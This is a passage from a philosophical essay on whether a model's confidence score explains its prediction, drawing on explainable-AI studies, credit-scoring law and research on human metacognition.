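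Both kinds of explanation led to significantly higher task scores and trust than in the control group. The table gives the size of each difference, where 0 means no difference and 1 would mean that everyone who saw explanations scored higher than everyone who did not.

| Study and explanation | Task score | Reported trust |
|---|---|---|
| Income, table | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Income, graph | 0.62 | 0.51 |
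| Employees leaving, table | 0.85 | 0.34 |
| Employees leaving, graph | 0.87 | 0.43 |

Task scores did not differ significantly between graphs and tables. In the income study, but not in the other, participants trusted the model more and were more satisfied with graphs than with tables.

These differences are less impressive once we know what the control group saw. It saw the three people and their predicted labels, but no confidence scores at all. The other groups saw how confidence varied from case to case, and the questions were about confidence. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of explaining a confidence from the benefit of seeing any confidence scores in the first place. The scoring made things worse for the control group. Someone who guesses among three options is right a third of the time, so each guess loses a point on average:

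$$\tfrac{1}{3}(1)+\tfrac{2}{3}(-2)=-1$$

A control participant with no idea of the answer did best by declining to choose and scoring zero.

Participants who saw explanations could sometimes read the answer off the display. Le and colleagues also asked them to write down why they chose each answer. For features that were categories, such as occupation, 89% of the reasons coded for correct answers in the income study relied on the displayed examples without mentioning a pattern, but for numerical features, such as hours worked, nearly all described a trend. This suggests that participants had learned something more general about the model from the numerical features.

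In the study of employees, the explanations displayed job levels as numbers, and many participants wrongly assumed that the confidence rose or fell steadily with the level. Another participant saw how pay affected the confidence for a sales representative but was unwilling to apply this to a laboratory technician. In logistic regression the trend is the same for both jobs, but the caution was sensible because it might differ in many other models.

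Dorsch and Moll report that the explanations made users more accurate and more likely to switch to the model's prediction, but the studies measured neither effect. Participants never predicted anyone's income or whether anyone would leave, so they had no predictions of their own to switch from. The trust ratings also don't measure whether people would follow the model only when it was right. Le and colleagues left the explanations' effect on decisions to future work.

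Dorsch and Moll also reverse an example from the 2022 paper. They write that changing a person's marital status from married to divorced lowered the confidence. In the paper, the model labels a divorced or widowed 34-year-old "under $50,000" with a margin of 91.5%, and changing the status to married lowers the margin to 43.6%.

Dorsch and Deroy cite the same work more accurately, as evidence that counterfactual explanations help people understand confidence scores. It provides some evidence of that, despite the weak control group. But it does not support the claim that confidence explains a prediction, because the explanations in these studies were of the confidence itself.

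### Guaranteeing a minimum confidence

A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would lower the model's confidence. Chagas and colleagues instead look for facts that are enough to keep it high. They start from a standard method that finds a set of facts about a case that guarantees the label, whatever the other facts are. Removing any fact from the set would lose that guarantee. The set's minimum confidence threshold is the lowest confidence the model could have in any case that shares those facts.

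In their toy example, two trees classify irises, and a negative total means *setosa*. Consider a flower with a petal width of 1.9. The second tree outputs −2, while the first outputs either −3 or −1, depending on the petal length. The total is therefore −5 or −3. Both are negative, so the petal width alone guarantees the label *setosa*. The total closer to zero gives the minimum confidence:

$$1-\frac{1}{1+e^{3}}\approx 0.953$$

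Suppose this flower's petal length makes the total −5, so the model is 99.3% confident. The petal width alone explains why the label is *setosa*, but it guarantees a confidence of only 95.3%. Guaranteeing 99% also requires the petal length, so the petal length helps explain the high confidence even though it isn't needed to explain the label.

For real models, a program starts with all the facts about a case and tries dropping them one at a time. After dropping each fact, it calculates the lowest confidence that is still possible. If this is at or above the level the user asked for, the program leaves the fact out. Otherwise, it puts the fact back.

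Chagas and colleagues tried this on several datasets, including the census data behind the income task, with 14 facts per person. In one case, the model was 98% confident. Five facts guaranteed the label but only 51% confidence, while a different set of six guaranteed 89%. Occupation and age were in the first set but not the second, which instead included marital status, working hours and capital losses. The best explanation of the confidence therefore sometimes leaves out facts used to explain the label.

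Across 100 people with the same label as this person, the model's confidence averaged 87%. Explanations of the label used 4.9 facts on average and guaranteed a confidence of at least 58% on average. Raising that guarantee to 84% took 6.7 facts. For the other label, confidence averaged 77%, and raising the guarantee from 55% to 74% increased the average number of facts from 7.4 to 9.9. These guarantees may be too pessimistic because they allow for any combination of the remaining facts, including some that no real person has, such as being a husband who has never married.

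The method also shows that, even on the rival view, the two questions should not be separated too sharply. Any set of facts that guarantees at least 84% confidence in "over $50,000" also guarantees the label "over $50,000". A full explanation of the confidence therefore explains the label too, although an explanation of the label need not explain the confidence. But it explains the label by citing facts about the person, which the confidence figure alone does not contain.

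### The circularity objection

A more direct objection is that confidence cannot explain a prediction because the explanation would be circular. "The model predicted that he earns over $50,000 because it was confident that he earns over $50,000" sounds a lot like a joke in Molière's comedy *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673). Examiners ask a medical student why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to induce sleep, and they applaud and admit him to the profession.

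Philosophers agree more widely that the student's answer is bad than on why. Taylor's *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle* describes several complaints. The main one is that an explanation has to cite something other than the thing it explains, and opium's power to induce sleep may be nothing more than the fact that it reliably does so. Joseph Glanvill made this complaint in the seventeenth century when he called the claim that fire burns because of its heat "an empty dry return to the Question". Another is that the power merely stands in for the real mechanism. A doctor would want to know that opium contains substances, such as morphine, that bind to receptors in the brain.

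The charge of circularity is partly right. When a model picks the more probable of two labels, predicting "over" just means giving "over" more than half of the probability, so "it predicted 'over' because it gave 'over' more than 50%" is circular. But "90%" is more specific than "more than 50%". Taylor points out that some philosophers accept explanations in which the two facts are very close, such as "the paint is red because it is scarlet". Scarlet paint has to be red, but it could have been red in a different shade. Similarly, a model that is 90% confident in "over" has to predict "over", but it could have made the same prediction at 55%.

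"Because it was 90% confident" is therefore not strictly circular, but it doesn't explain why the model didn't choose the label "under". In the same way, "because it is scarlet" doesn't explain why paint isn't blue.

The doctor's confidence in Dorsch and Moll's footnote is a better explanation, but only because it is confidence in a diagnosis and explains something else, the choice of a treatment. In the footnote's claim about models, the confidence is in the very prediction it is supposed to explain. A closer parallel to the doctor would be a system that recommends an investigation because its model is 90% confident that a child is at risk, since the recommendation is clearly distinct from the confidence.

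Taylor thinks an explanation must meet two conditions. It must report that one thing really depends on another, and the dependence must be the kind that the situation calls for. The student's answer might meet the first condition if opium's effects depend on a power, but it fails the second because a medical examination calls for a mechanism. An answer that cites the model's confidence could fail in the same way. Even if the label depends on the confidence in some sense, a social worker who asks why the tool flagged a family probably wants to hear about the family.

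### What program explanation can save

A defender of the footnote can appeal to a theory by the philosophers Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Suppose water boils in a sealed flask and the glass cracks. Particular molecules hit the glass hard enough to start the crack. But it is still informative to say the flask cracked because the water was boiling, since other molecules would have done the same if those had missed. Jackson and Pettit call this a program explanation.

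In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit defines a higher-level property, such as boiling, as "programming for" an effect if the lower-level state that actually underlies the property produces the effect, and any other state that could have underlain the property would also have produced it.

By this definition, 90% confidence in "over $50,000" programs for that label. Any pair of scores with the same gap in the same direction would have given the same confidence and the same label. As in the boiling water example, the confidence provides this information and the exact scores do not. But the explanation still has to name the label, as on Lewis's account, because "90% confident" alone could apply to either one.

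Pettit distinguishes programming for an effect from making a difference to it, which also requires that the property's absence program for the effect's absence. The executive's 90% fails this test, because without it the model might have been 80% confident in "over" and predicted the same thing. The defender could instead cite the model's being more than 50% confident in "over". That passes the test, but with two labels it is just the prediction described in another way.

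How much this matters depends on what an explanation requires. Pettit's paper addresses the exclusion problem, the more general worry that lower-level causes seem to leave no causal role for higher-level properties. The philosophers Christian List and Peter Menzies answer it by arguing that higher-level properties can make a difference. Pettit thinks programming for the effect is a simpler solution. The executive's 90% helps explain the label a little if Pettit's standard is right, but not if an explanation has to cite something that made a difference.

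Confidence may also be the wrong kind of property. Bliss and Fernández (2010) argue in *Program explanation and higher-order properties* that the theory works for higher-level properties but not for higher-order ones. On one common account of the distinction, the temperature of water is a higher-level property because it belongs to the water as a whole and depends on the motion of its parts. The fragility of a glass is a higher-order property because being fragile means having some other property that makes the glass break easily. A power to induce sleep would also be higher-order.

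Softmax confidence is harder to classify, but it looks more like fragility than temperature, because having 90% confidence in "over" amounts to having some pair of scores with a particular gap. If so, and if Bliss and Fernández are right, program explanation may not apply to it at all.

The theory supports confidence much more clearly as an explanation of why a system displayed a prediction for one person and not another. Taylor notes that even the sleep-inducing power is more acceptable in a comparison. For example, Laura fell asleep faster than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has that power, and Sarah had not. Similarly, a system that withholds predictions below 80% confidence would display one for the executive but not for a neighbor at 60%. A confidence of at least 80% programs for displaying a prediction, and a lower confidence programs for displaying none, so the confidence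 makes a difference. The explanation is not circular, because being confident and displaying a prediction are different things.

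## The view that decision-makers are owed reasons about the case

Another objection is that a confidence gives no reasons about the case, meaning facts about the person or situation that count for or against a recommendation. In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that people who must answer for a decision that a system helped them make often need to know why the system made its recommendation, and that the best way to explain this is to give such reasons. A hiring manager who sees "90% confident" may learn how likely the system is to be right about an applicant, but learns nothing about what the applicant has done.

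### From responsibility to reasons

The argument starts from the claim that when a decision can seriously harm someone, there should be a person who can fairly be blamed if it was wrong. People who may be blamed have an incentive to take care, and a victim can ask them to apologize and make amends. In the main example, April, a Black woman, applies for a job at a company where Herbert is a human resources manager. If a fully automated system rejects April because of her race and gender, no person has rejected her, and it is unclear whom she could blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

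It can be hard to hold any one person responsible for a system's errors, even obvious candidates such as its developers and the managers who bought it, because so many people contribute to it. They may have had no way to foresee the particular error, or the system may be the least biased one anyone could have built. Baum and colleagues conclude that a person should often make the final decision. They allow exceptions, such as film recommendations, where little is at stake, and some driving decisions, where there is no time for an explanation.

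Putting Herbert in charge is not enough, though. According to a condition widely discussed in philosophy, people are responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. One action can have several descriptions. Suppose someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and also, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbor. They are responsible for turning on the light but not for electrocuting the neighbor. Similarly, if Herbert follows a biased recommendation from a system he had good reason to think was unbiased, he is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her.

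An explanation could show Herbert that the system had marked April down for her race, and he would then know that following its advice meant discriminating. The bias could also be indirect. If the explanation showed that the system relied on her college, her hobbies and her zip code, Herbert might notice that the college is historically Black and that most people in the neighborhood are Black. He could then check how the system rated applicants with similar profiles. Baum and colleagues admit that an explanation does not guarantee that he will notice the problem, but it makes noticing it much easier.

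They think the explanation should usually give the system's reasons, because that is how people explain recommendations to each other and settle disagreements. By a system's reasons they mean the information in its input that led to the recommendation, whether or not that information is true or supports the recommendation. A system can have reasons in this sense without being aware of anything. The model computes its confidence from the input and does not receive it as information about April, so the confidence is not one of its reasons. On this account, "because it was 90% confident" is not a reason explanation, although it could be another kind of explanation.

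Nobody can read these reasons directly off a neural network. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the network for cases similar to April's, and taking the reasons from that model. They compare this to LIME, a popular tool that highlights the inputs most important to a prediction, such as the long neck in a picture of a giraffe.

This is a weak point in the argument. To know what he is doing, Herbert needs the reasons that actually led to the recommendation, but a simpler model could agree with the original about April while relying on different facts. Confidence has the advantage that researchers can often check its calibration, while it is much harder to test whether a stated reason was the real one.

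### A disagreement about one applicant

In Baum and colleagues' more detailed version of the example, the system recommends three finalists and leaves April out, although she is in its top ten. Herbert has read the ten applications himself and put her in his top three. She has more relevant experience than most, excellent grades from Yale, a useful foreign language and a period of work abroad. These are good reasons, but not strong enough that he should ignore a system that a trustworthy organization has accredited.

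The system might be wrong because of a bug or a bias against women of color, or it might have found a pattern that Herbert missed. For example, people with April's combination of strengths might tend to leave quickly for better jobs. Herbert cannot tell which is true. Baum and colleagues conclude that, without an explanation, his decision would be arbitrary whether he kept April or dropped her.

Such disagreements may be rare, but Baum and colleagues argue that they are the cases that matter, because a system that only ever confirms what Herbert already thinks is pointless. That goes too far, since agreement can be informative too. If Herbert was unsure about a finalist, he could learn something from a reliable system that independently chose the same person, and he would learn more if it was 95% confident than if it was 55% confident.

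### What "90% confident" would add

Suppose the system reports that it is 90% confident that April does not belong in the top three. Suppose also that its confidences are calibrated, and that Herbert is right about 70% of the time in cases like this. They disagree on a yes-or-no question, so exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the probability that it is the system is

$$\frac{0.9\times 0.3}{0.9\times 0.3+0.1\times 0.7}\approx 0.79$$

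Herbert would then have a good reason to drop April. If the system were only 60% confident, the same calculation would give 39%, and he should keep her. Neither decision would be arbitrary, even though he would not know why the system left her out.

Baum and colleagues partly anticipate this in a footnote about track records. They accept that Herbert could sometimes rely on the system's record or on his own, but point out that the two records may be equally good. This is less of a problem for confidence, which varies from case to case. Herbert and the system might each be right 80% of the time overall, while the system is right 95% of the time when it is very confident.

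They also point out a more serious difficulty, which is that it can be hard to tell whether anyone has succeeded at a task like finding the best applicant. A company rarely learns how the people it rejected would have done. If it trained the system on its managers' past choices, a calibrated 90% would mean that those managers rejected about 90% of the applicants who got that rating. If the managers discriminated, the system could be perfectly calibrated and still biased.

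Even when success is measured well, calibration across all applicants can hide errors about some of them. Suppose the system makes 1,000 recommendations at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. Fifty of them are about Black women, and it gets only 25 of those right. It is then right about 875 of the other 950 applicants, or 92%. The system's confidence matches its overall accuracy, but it is right only half the time about applicants like April.

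Confidence could therefore help Herbert choose a better shortlist without enabling him to tell whether he was discriminating. This is a problem for the view that people only need to know how reliable a system is, because Herbert is answerable for how he treats April as well as for how often he picks good finalists.

Reasons would also help Herbert find out why he and the system disagree. Baum and colleagues distinguish disagreements about the facts from disagreements about what the facts count for. If the system rejected April for having less work experience than the others, and he thought she had more, he can check her application again. If it treated her qualifications as a sign that she would soon leave, he can ask himself how much that matters for this job. He may also know something missing from the system's data, such as that she has just moved to the city to be near her family.

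Confidence has a place in this account, because people and systems can also differ in how certain they are of a fact. If the system reported that it was 60% confident that her previous job was full-time, Herbert would know what to check. But the 90% is confidence in the recommendation itself rather than in a fact that bears on it.

Baum and colleagues think counterfactual explanations would make disagreements harder to resolve than reasons would. In their example, Yale admitted April after her mother bribed the school, so the system gives her no credit for the degree and also counts the bribe against her as a sign of poor character. Herbert, who has few scruples, agrees about the degree but thinks the bribe counts in her favor because it shows her family is rich and well connected. If the system reports only that it would have recommended April had there been no bribe, he can't tell whether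 the bribe merely canceled the credit for Yale or also counted against her.

Confidences can help with this. Suppose the system gives April a 10% probability of belonging in the top three, and Herbert asks what the figure would be if she had gone to an ordinary university and nobody had paid a bribe. If it is still 10%, the bribe only canceled the credit for Yale, but if it is 30%, the bribe also counted against her. The system would reject her either way, so a counterfactual that gave only the recommendation would not reveal the difference. This favors Dorsch and Moll's proposal to combine counterfactuals with confidences. But Herbert has to think of the right question, which he would not need to do if he were given the reasons directly.

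### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Herbert's system makes a recommendation and then defends it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, thinks that systems should often not make a recommendation. He asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do, even when unsure, and explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. He thinks most decision-support systems are like Bluster.

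His alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, lets the decision-maker choose which options to examine. His example is a system that helps doctors diagnose skin lesions by highlighting the three most likely of seven possible conditions. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system lists the evidence for it, such as scarring, occasional bleeding and the lesion's position on the back. It also lists the evidence against it, such as the lesion's asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of color. The doctor can then do the same for melanoma, a more dangerous cancer.

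This design still uses the model's probabilities to choose which conditions to highlight. Suppose they are 45% for basal cell carcinoma, 30% for melanoma, 15% for actinic keratosis (a rough patch caused by the sun) and 10% for the other four conditions together. A system that highlighted every condition within 30 points of the most likely would show the first three. The probabilities would explain why melanoma was on the list and a harmless growth was not. Miller suggests that the system might keep the numbers hidden, because doctors who see them might fixate on the most likely condition. Without the numbers, however, a doctor could not distinguish this case from one in which the top two conditions were almost equally likely.

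One of the tools that Miller lists for producing such evidence, called weights of evidence, also shows what a confidence leaves out. It measures how much more common a sign is when a hypothesis is true than when it is false. With invented figures, suppose that the odds of basal cell carcinoma are even before the doctor considers four signs. Bleeding is three times as common with this cancer as without it, and scarring twice as common, while asymmetry and itching are each half as common. If the signs are independent, the odds become

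$$1\times 3\times 2\times \tfrac12\times\tfrac12=1.5$$

which is a probability of 60%. A second patient might have only one relevant sign, 1.5 times as common with the cancer, and would also get 60%. The confidence is the same, but the first patient has strong evidence on both sides and the second has hardly any evidence at all. If the doctor knows that the first patient's scar came from an old injury, she can remove it from the calculation, which lowers the probability to about 43%. She could not make that correction if all she had was the 60%.

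Miller's paper proposes the design but does not test it. The show of hands is weak evidence, because people may like a design that doesn't improve their decisions. Miller describes an experiment in which the designs that best discouraged people from following wrong advice were also the ones they liked least. He also concedes that decision-makers may ignore evidence just as they often ignore explanations, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than reading a recommendation. He recommends the approach for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes that people have time to think about.

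### When a score decides

Lawmakers have faced a similar question about credit scores. A credit score expresses the predicted probability that an applicant will default, meaning fail to repay. This differs from confidence in the narrow sense, which is the probability that the model's prediction is correct. Suppose a model gives an applicant a 30% chance of defaulting, and the bank refuses anyone above 20% because one default costs it more than several good loans earn. A classifier would predict with 70% confidence that the applicant will repay, but the bank still refuses the loan.

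A credit score and a model's reported confidence both condense the facts of a case into a single figure, but the credit score has the better claim to explain the decision. The Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* defines a credit scoring system as one that determines, alone or together with other information, whether an applicant counts as creditworthy. When a lender refuses everyone below a cutoff, the score determines the decision. Citing the score to explain a refusal is not circular, because the score is clearly distinct from the refusal and a better score would have led to approval.

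In the US, section 1002.9 of Regulation B requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific, principal reasons for the refusal, or to tell them that they have a right to ask for those reasons. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended other parts of the regulation in April 2026. Its guide for examiners, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2026), issued that July, still includes the duty to give specific reasons. In May 2025, the CFPB withdrew *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), its guidance on applying this duty to complex algorithms, but the regulation remained in place.

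A sample refusal letter from the CFPB tells applicants that they did not score enough points, and then gives the reasons they "did not score well compared with other applicants", such as their type of occupation or insufficient bank references. The letter mentions the score mainly as the result that these reasons explain.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, describes two acceptable ways to find those reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. The two methods can give different reasons. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for length of residence and 10 for occupation. If people who only just passed averaged 15 and 14, length of residence is the main reason. If all applicants averaged 12 and 20, it is occupation. Both answers are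 correct, but the first explains why the applicant did worse than people who barely passed, and the second why they did worse than applicants in general.

The rule requires less than Baum and colleagues want. The reasons must be factors that the lender scored, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The lender can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short. The lender must list "age of automobile" if it was a main factor, even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. Herbert would need to know more than this to settle his disagreement with the system.

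A separate US statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires lenders to disclose a credit score that they used in a refusal, along with the main factors that lowered it. According to the CFPB commentary, disclosing them does not satisfy the duty to give specific reasons for the refusal. A refused applicant can therefore be entitled to both the score and the reasons.

The EU's highest court dealt with a related question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk. When she asked how it had reached this result, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. The score could not explain the refusal because, according to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information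 she received, including the score, suggested that her credit was very good.

The CJEU held that people in her position have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The explanation must be clear enough for them to challenge the decision, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be adequate. The judges added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far changes in her data would have led to a different result. This is in effect a counterfactual explanation, so the judges were more favorable to counterfactuals than Baum and colleagues are.

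In this judgment, the court did not directly decide whether a score alone could count as an explanation, but it treated the score as a result that needed explaining. Its 2023 ruling in a case about the German company SCHUFA supports the same view. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer someone a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. A company whose score counts as a decision therefore cannot explain that decision just by citing the score.

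The EU's AI Act of 2024 entitles the organizations that use a high-risk system and the people it affects to different information. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring and credit scoring. Article 13 requires providers to give the organizations enough information to interpret the system's output, including how accurate the system is. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that seriously affect them, which must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. A reported confidence could help to describe the system's role, for example if an official reviewed only recommendations with a confidence below 80%, but it would be a poor account of the main elements of a decision to reject someone.

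Under the Act as adopted, both articles would apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit.

### Experts and applicants

Defenders of Dorsch and Moll can accept most of this. Dorsch and Moll proposed that a system should give its confidence together with a reason and a counterfactual, so their proposal doesn't depend on confidence being adequate alone. A letter with an applicant's score, the factors that lowered it and the changes that would have altered the result would look much like their template.

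The credit rule also does not refute the claim that confidence partly explains a prediction, since an insufficient explanation can still be a partial one. Two applicants may both have lived at their addresses for only a few months, and the bank may approve one because her other points lifted her above the cutoff. The other applicant's total score helps explain why he was refused, even though the bank must also tell him what lowered it. The score helps explain the refusal because the bank compares it with a cutoff and acts on the result. The same argument applies to a model's confidence only if the confidence plays a similar role.

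Defenders can also point out that these laws mostly protect people who have been refused something, while Dorsch and Moll are writing about experts who receive advice. A loan officer sees hundreds of applications, so calibrated confidence is useful to her, and she can look at the file and overrule the system. An applicant usually sees one decision and cannot overrule it. He wants to know whether it rested on a mistake or on something he can change, so the system's success rate with other people is not much use to him.

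The difference is real, but the expert often has to explain the decision to the applicant. The CFPB commentary covers applications that score too low for automatic approval but too high for automatic refusal, and so go to a loan officer for review. If she refuses one, the reasons given to the applicant must come from both the scoring system and her own review. A loan officer who had seen only "90% confident" could not give the scoring system's reasons.

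## Whether the parallel with human explanation holds

Dorsch and Moll support the footnote's claim with a single example, a doctor who might explain a choice of treatment by saying that they were confident in the diagnosis, based on the patient's symptoms and test results. Doctors do say such things, but their confidence in a diagnosis explains the choice of treatment, while the model's confidence is supposed to explain the prediction itself.

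### The diagnosis and the treatment

Suppose a doctor prescribes antibiotics for a man with a fever, a cough and a shadow on his chest X-ray. The symptoms and the X-ray support her diagnosis of bacterial pneumonia, and her confidence in it helps explain the prescription. If the X-ray had been clear, she would have been less confident and might have ordered another test before prescribing.

How confident she needs to be depends on the treatment. Let $p$ be her confidence that the patient has the disease, $B$ the benefit of treating someone who has it, and $H$ the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Treatment is worthwhile on average if $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)H$, which means

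$$p>\frac{H}{H+B}$$

If the benefit is four times the harm, as it might be for a short course of antibiotics, the doctor should treat at any confidence above 20%. If the harm is four times the benefit, as it might be for a risky operation, she should wait until she is more than 80% confident. At 60% she would prescribe the antibiotics but not operate. Her confidence and the relative size of the benefit and harm together explain why she chose one action over another.

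A doctor's confidence in her diagnosis can help explain why she chose a treatment, but it does not explain the diagnosis in the same way. If a colleague asked why she diagnosed pneumonia, she would point to the shadow on the X-ray, not to her confidence. In the income task, the model's prediction of "over $50,000" corresponds to the diagnosis, and nothing corresponds to the treatment.

For the parallel to be closer, the system must act on the prediction. Suppose a housing office reserves cheap flats for people who earn under $50,000. It has no time to check everyone's income, so its system recommends asking for a payslip whenever the model is at least 80% confident that an applicant earns more than that. The model labels both the executive and his neighbor "over $50,000", but it is 90% confident about the executive and 60% confident about his neighbor, so the system recommends asking only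 the executive. The model's confidence can explain why the system treated the two men differently, which their shared label cannot.

| Case | Supporting facts | What the confidence is in | What it is meant to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Symptoms, X-ray | Pneumonia | Prescribing antibiotics |
| Footnote | Job, education | Income over $50,000 | Predicting "over $50,000" |
| Housing office | Job, education | Income over $50,000 | Asking for a payslip |

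Dorsch and Moll might reply that giving a diagnosis is also something the doctor does. She could have written "suspected pneumonia" in the patient's notes, and if she wrote "pneumonia" instead, her confidence explains why. This is a fair point about doctors, but it extends only to systems that can withhold or qualify their predictions. An ordinary classifier gives its label however low its confidence is, so it has no weaker option like "suspected over $50,000".

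### Reasons and causes

In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson held that we explain an action by citing something the person wanted and a belief that the action would help achieve it. For example, a doctor prescribes antibiotics because she wants her patient to recover and believes they will help. Davidson argued that the desire and the belief explain the action because they caused it. Otherwise, it would be hard to distinguish the reason someone acted on from other reasons they had. The doctor may have a second reason to prescribe the antibiotics, such as pleasing a friend who sells them, but prescribe them only to help her patient.

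Davidson's account helps Dorsch and Moll explain why the doctor treats the patient. If beliefs cause actions, a firmer belief could cause a doctor to act when a weaker one would not. But the account doesn't help them explain the diagnosis, because the diagnosis is the doctor's belief that the patient has pneumonia, and that belief can't be one of its own causes.

A fact can also explain an action without being a reason the person acted on. In *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, Sandis (2021) gives the example of missing a lecture after oversleeping. Oversleeping explains the absence, but it isn't anyone's reason for staying away. Philosophers call it an explanatory reason. They distinguish this from a motivating reason, which the person took to favor the action, and a normative reason, which does favor it. One fact can play several of these roles. In an example from Alvarez (2008), someone eats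 more spinach because they need iron, and that need both motivates and justifies the choice. The patient's pneumonia also plays both roles for the doctor.

It is less clear that her confidence plays either role. Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez hold that motivating reasons are usually facts about the world, or what the person takes to be facts, rather than states of mind. In Alvarez's example, someone deciding whether to give a cousin money thinks about the cousin's finances, not about their own beliefs. Freitag's *Reasons and 'because'* (2024) draws the opposite conclusion from similar cases. Freitag thinks that when Mary says she is going to London "because John is there", her reason is her belief that John is there. But he agrees that she is thinking about John, not herself, and that she expresses her belief without describing it.

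Both sides accept that people normally give their reasons by talking about the world, and that matters more here than whether Freitag is right that reasons are states of mind. Gareth Evans made a related point in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). Someone who wants to know whether they believe there will be a third world war has to think about world affairs, just as they would to work out whether there will be one. Richard Moran later made this idea central to his account of how people know their own minds. On this view, a doctor who is asked why she believes her patient has pneumonia should talk about the patient, and if she answers "I was confident", she is talking about herself instead.

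In exceptional cases, a person's state of mind is their reason. Freitag discusses someone who suspects that they are paranoid and sees a psychiatrist "because I think I am being followed". Someone on the way to the police could say the same words, but their reason would concern the people following them. "Because I was confident" is ambiguous in a similar way. If the doctor says it about the antibiotics, she may just mean "because he had pneumonia", while indicating how firmly she believed it. If she says it about not ordering another scan, her confidence may itself be her reason, since the scan would have been meant to make her more certain.

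### What "because I was sure" usually answers

Suppose a quiz contestant buzzes before the host finishes a question about Australia's capital, and answers "Canberra". "Because I was sure" would be a good answer if a friend later asked why the contestant buzzed so early, but a poor one if the friend asked why they said "Canberra". A better answer to the second question would be that Canberra is the capital, or that the contestant once lived there.

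Of the four questions about a prediction, "because I was sure" most naturally explains why someone gave an answer at all instead of waiting, checking or keeping quiet. Confidence explains the same thing for a system that withholds predictions below a confidence threshold. The parallel with people is good in this case, but the footnote's example doesn't distinguish why the model gave an answer from why it chose that label.

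People also say they were sure in order to reassure others, which answers why others should believe them. Some say it because they have no better explanation. Someone who recognizes a former teacher in a crowd may be unable to say which features they recognized. "I was just sure" then means that they can't explain how they knew. If a system's designers say "because it was confident" to admit the same thing, users should not mistake it for an explanation of the label.

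### How people come to be confident

The second premise of Dorsch and Moll's argument is that people's confidence is part of why they decide as they do. This depends partly on when and how confidence arises. *Metacognition* (2012), a review of research on how people assess their own thinking, contrasts two approaches. Kepecs and Mainen equate confidence with the evidence for one choice over another, while Yeung and Summerfield emphasize what the brain does after the choice.

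Fleming and Daw (2017) put these ideas into a common mathematical framework in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*. A person watches a display and says whether it is moving left or right. The display produces a noisy internal signal $X$ that averages +1 for rightward movement and −1 for leftward movement. The person answers "right" if $X$ is above zero and "left" otherwise.

In what Fleming and Daw call a first-order model, the same signal also determines the confidence. If the noise follows a bell curve with variance $\sigma^2$, and both directions are equally common, the probability that the movement is to the right works out as

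$$P(\text{right}\mid X)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2X/\sigma^2}}$$

This is the sigmoid function again, and $2X/\sigma^2$ corresponds to the gap between a classifier's two scores. With a variance of 1, a signal of 1.1 gives a gap of 2.2 and a confidence of 90%, the same as the executive's. If people worked this way, their confidence would relate to their choices as softmax confidence relates to a label. We could learn something from "I was 90% sure" about the signal that caused the choice, but the confidence would not be a further cause.

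A first-order model can't always explain people's confidence, because people sometimes notice that they have just made a mistake. In such a model with two options, a person's confidence in their choice can never fall below 50%, because they choose whichever option the signal favors.

One way to allow for this is to let evidence keep arriving after the choice. Suppose the signal is 0.3, so the person answers "right" with 65% confidence. A moment later, a second signal of −0.8 arrives from the same display. The total is now −0.5, and the formula gives 27%. The person now thinks their answer was probably wrong, and this new confidence doesn't explain why they gave it.

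Fleming and Daw favor a more general, second-order model, in which different but related signals determine the choice and the confidence. In this model, people judge their own choices much as they would judge someone else's. To judge another person's choice, they would consider what they have seen themselves, what that person chose and how reliable that person's view is likely to be. They likewise treat their own action as evidence. If someone pressed "right", some signal in them must have supported "right", even if the signal available to them now does not.

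Several findings fit this account. People with blindsight, who have lost conscious vision through damage to the visual cortex, may identify things in front of them much more often than chance while having little idea of when they are right. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports two experiments in which people's confidence better distinguished their right answers from their wrong ones when they had information about their own response before rating their confidence. The model also predicts that this information should lower confidence overall, which happened in only one of the experiments. Some other findings don't favor one model over another. For instance, confidence tends to rise with the strength of the evidence when people are right and fall with it when they are wrong, but Fleming and Daw show that all the models they compare can produce this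 pattern.

The second-order model counts against using confidence to explain a choice that someone has already made, but it is compatible with the doctor's explanation. If she evaluates her diagnosis only after reaching it, her confidence comes too late to affect the diagnosis, but it can still affect the treatment, which comes later.

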